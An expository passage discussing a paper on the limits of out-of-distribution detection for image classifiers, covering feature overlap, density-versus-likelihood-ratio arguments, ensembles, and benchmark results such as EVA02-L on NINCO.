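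In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in its training required it to separate the two. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

The paper then measured how much of the error comes from the features. It trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, which no real detector could do, and treated the remaining error as irreducible. With DINOv2, a large network pretrained on web images, this error was over 5% on the ImageNet-OOD test set. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

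Ordinary detectors did much worse than this limit, partly because many features do not help distinguish known from unknown images. Choosing the best features for a given set of unknown images improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But those features made detection worse on other sets, so a developer cannot choose them without samples of the unknown classes.

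The paper gives examples of both possible errors with softmax scores. Photographs that show several known classes often get uncertain scores, although they are clearly not unknown. Separating them from images of new classes gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with images of striped textures, which detectors could not tell from known images. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images in the "striped" class often show zebras, which are a known class, so some of these supposed errors may have been correct.

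One reply is that a detector should measure uncertainty about the model instead of uncertainty about the label. A developer can train several networks and check whether they disagree, expecting them to agree near the training data and differ elsewhere. The paper argues that this disagreement shrinks as the amount of known training data grows. Networks trained on unlimited photographs of cats and trucks might agree on every input, even photographs of dogs, which belong to neither class. In the paper's experiment with three classes, more training data made detection worse.

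Another reply is to model the known inputs directly and reject those with a low probability density. The paper answers with an example on the number line. Suppose known inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under the known distribution, so a density threshold treats them alike. Whether an input is likely to be unknown depends instead on the ratio

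$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} = e^{2x-2}$$

This is about 7.4 at $x = 2$ and 0.0025 at $x = -2$. Rejecting both points catches a typical unknown input but also needlessly rejects a known one.

The example also shows a problem with the paper's recommendation to develop methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Calculating the ratio requires the distribution of unknown inputs, which nobody has for unknown unknown classes. The paper addresses this problem when it discusses adding an "anything else" class, which it says works only if the training examples represent the inputs that will arrive. In its test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples to reject were cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice.

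The strongest practical reply is that a detector can be useful even if it answers the wrong question. EVA02-L rejected about 83% of NINCO's unknown images while accepting 95% of known ones, which would help in many applications. The paper accepts that detectors can do reasonably well on standard tests and that extensive pretraining usually helps. Its argument rules out relying on such a detector for every unknown class, a narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

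Balachandran presents the document study as complementary to the paper. The score of 0.326 came from a correctable mistake, so not every failure is fundamental. But in 19 correct set-ups, a classifier trained with examples of the unknown class separated it well, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, while detectors without such examples did not perform as well. The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues with the correct class names are consistent with this. The features often contain the information needed to reject an unknown class, but the detector has no way to determine which part of it to use.

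A sharper definition cannot supply that missing information, but it can keep people from confusing whether an input comes from a different distribution with whether it belongs to a new class. For example, an image of a 7 from a new scanner comes from a different distribution but still belongs to the class "7". A developer who wants a detector to reject only new classes should therefore include altered images of known classes among the test inputs it has to accept.
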